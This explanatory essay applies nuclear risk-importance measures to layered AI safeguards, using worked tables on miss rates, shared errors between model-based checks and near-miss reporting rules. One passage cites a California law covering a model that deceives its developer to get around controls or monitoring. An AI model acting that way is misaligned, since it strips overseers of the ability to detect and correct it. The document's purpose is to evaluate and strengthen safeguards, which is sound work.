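The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary of risk terms describes Fussell–Vesely importance as a component's relative contribution to the risk, which makes it an attributable fraction for the component's failures. Laitonen and Niemelä (2014) point out in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* that risk reduction worth contains the same information, since it equals 1/(1 − Fussell–Vesely). Risk achievement worth measures how much the risk would rise if the component were lost, and the prevented fraction is 1 − 1/(risk achievement worth). In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) recommended risk reduction worth for choosing improvements and risk achievement worth for deciding what to keep reliable.

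Suppose an AI service gets 1,000 hazardous requests a year. One check misses 10% of them, and a second, independent check misses 1%. A request causes an incident only if both checks miss it, so the service has 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 incident a year.

| | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hazards missed | 10% | 1% |
| Incidents per year if it never missed | 0 | 0 |
| Fussell–Vesely importance | 100% | 100% |
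| Incidents per year without it | 10 | 100 |
| Risk achievement worth | 10 | 100 |
| Prevented fraction | 90% | 99% |

Anyone investigating the year's one incident would correctly conclude that both failures were necessary, so each has an attributable fraction of 100%. But even a perfect investigation of that incident would not reveal that dropping the second check would cause ten times as many incidents as dropping the first.

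Companies probably weaken safeguards more often than they remove them. If the first check's miss rate rises from 10% to 11%, incidents rise from 1 to 1.1 a year, but if the second check's miss rate rises from 1% to 2%, they rise from 1 to 2 a year. Engineers call this sensitivity to a single component's failure rate *Birnbaum importance*.

Counting what each check blocks can be even more misleading. If the checks run in sequence, the first blocks 900 requests and the second blocks 99 of the remaining 100. The first check looks nine times as useful, although the second would have blocked 891 of those 900 requests. The counts also depend on how many hazards arrive, just as the vaccine in the Kenyan study averts more cases in years with more influenza.

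Switching off the first check for a one-month trial would also provide little evidence, because at a rate of 10 incidents a year, there is a 43% chance of a month with no incidents.

Risk achievement worth has its own weakness because it assumes the rest of the system stays the same. If the second check is a human reviewer, removing the first check would give that person ten times as many hazardous requests to catch. If the reviewer then missed 3% of them instead of 1%, there would be 30 incidents a year instead of 10.

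### Thresholds for nuclear components

US nuclear plants may relax some quality requirements for components that matter little to safety. The Nuclear Energy Institute, or NEI, which represents the industry, published guidance in 2005 on how to identify them. A component is a candidate for the "safety-significant" category if it exceeds any of three thresholds:

- Its Fussell–Vesely importance, added up over all the ways it can fail, is above 0.005.
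- Its risk achievement worth is above 2.
- The risk achievement worth of a *common-cause failure*, in which one shared cause disables several components including this one, is above 20.

The third threshold is higher because it applies to the loss of two or more components at once. In NEI's worked example, a valve has a risk achievement worth of only 1.7, presumably because two similar valves can usually do its job. But if all three fail to open, the risk is 54 times as high, so the valve qualifies as safety-significant. It also qualifies on Fussell–Vesely importance, with a total of 0.011.

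A component below all three thresholds doesn't automatically count as unimportant. Analysts repeat the calculation with higher and lower rates of human error and common-cause failure, and an expert panel reviews the result. The NRC accepted this method for trial use in 2006, with the further protection that a plant may not remove safety equipment or let it stop working, even if the equipment ends up in the low category. Under an equivalent rule, an AI company could test a minor check less often but could not switch it off.

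The numbers themselves don't transfer to AI. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the NRC's chairman, says that any such criteria are partly arbitrary and that nobody knows how the choice of threshold relates to the frequency of core damage. The coding agent's confirmation step has a risk achievement worth of 50/27, or 1.9, just under NEI's second threshold, yet removing the step would nearly double the number of destroyed files.

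The committee also warned that components can be significant as a group even when none is significant individually. For the coding agent, removing the confirmation step everywhere would add 23 incidents a month, and giving every session broad permissions would add 30. Doing both, perhaps through a single "full autonomy" setting, would add 93. A company that reviews each proposal to loosen a safeguard separately could approve both without seeing the combined figure.

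### When safeguards miss the same things

The calculation for the two checks assumed that their misses were independent. The second check misses 10 requests a year. If some or all of these are among the 100 that the first check misses, there are more incidents:

| | Independent misses | Half of the second check's misses shared | All of them shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per year | 1 | 5 | 10 |
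| Without the first check | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Without the second check | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Risk achievement worth of the first check | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Risk achievement worth of the second check | 100 | 20 | 10 |

In the last column, the first check adds no protection, because it misses everything the second one misses. Its Fussell–Vesely importance is still 100%, since a perfect first check would prevent all ten incidents. Attributable fractions therefore don't show whether a check is valuable or useless here.

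The NRC's glossary illustrates common-cause failure with bad fuel oil that prevents two emergency generators from starting. Two AI checks could have a similar problem if both rely on the same model. Using different models helps, but perhaps less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer, share a base architecture or are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that question difficulty explained little of this trend.

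*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The best of 15 models was right on 90.5% of questions, while a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of questions, whereas just two models as accurate as the best would both be wrong on only 0.9% if their errors were independent.

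This is less discouraging for safeguards than for voting, because a hazard gets through a series of checks only if every check misses it. The joint failure rate on a Colombian law exam was 1.6%, much lower than the best model's 9.5%, though an exam is not a safety check. Letting any one of fifteen checks block a request also causes more false alarms.

A company can't establish that its checks are independent from the fact that they usually agree. Common methods for estimating error rates without known answers assume independent errors, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when models share errors. The company needs test requests that it already knows are hazardous. If the checks' misses are independent, running 1,000 of these requests through both should produce about one joint miss. Five or more would be strong evidence of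 a shared weakness, because independent checks would produce that many only about 0.4% of the time.

### What near misses add

If both checks examine every request, and neither is skipped because the other has already blocked it, the company can also learn from near misses:

| What happens to the 1,000 hazards | Independent misses | All of the second check's misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks catch it | 891 | 900 |
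| Only the first catches it | 9 | 0 |
| Only the second catches it | 99 | 90 |
| Neither catches it (incident) | 1 | 10 |

The two middle rows count the hazards that only one check stopped, so they show what each check contributes without anyone having to remove it. If the checks miss hazards independently, the company has 108 of these near misses to learn from and only one incident.

Automatic logs can't capture every near miss, since some end well only because a person noticed something odd. Aviation has collected reports of these since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with funding from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report any situation they believe compromised safety. The reports are confidential, and people who file within ten days get limited immunity from FAA penalties. According to NASA's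 *ASRS Database Online*, the resulting database is the world's largest collection of voluntary, confidential safety information.

The FAA nevertheless warns against using the reports to determine distributions or trends. People may not know about the reporting system, may have little reason to report, or may think an event too minor, so the reports cover an unknown share of what happened. NASA also doesn't verify the reports, which can contain errors because even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. But the FAA considers the reports very effective for identifying hazards and accident precursors, and a single report can prompt an investigation. An AI company could use its logs to measure how often events occur and voluntary reports to find hazards that the logs don't flag.

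AI has no widely adopted system for near misses, according to Sidhu and colleagues, and current rules require little reporting of them:

| Rule | Treatment of near misses |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" requires actual harm, so near misses are outside the definition |
| California's SB 53 | Covers one kind of event that need not have caused harm: a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk |
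| New York's RAISE Act | Uses California's definition |

California's clause excludes tests designed to elicit the deception. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of the three laws would require a company to report an ordinary near miss, such as a file deletion that a confirmation step stopped. The AI Incident Database also usually omits such cases, although they are the best evidence that a safeguard works.

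Some researchers want companies to report every near miss. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider reporting duty could burden both the companies and the authorities that have to read the reports. A yearly count of the hazards that each safeguard alone had stopped would take much less work, and a regulator would learn more from it about which safeguards a company can't safely do without.
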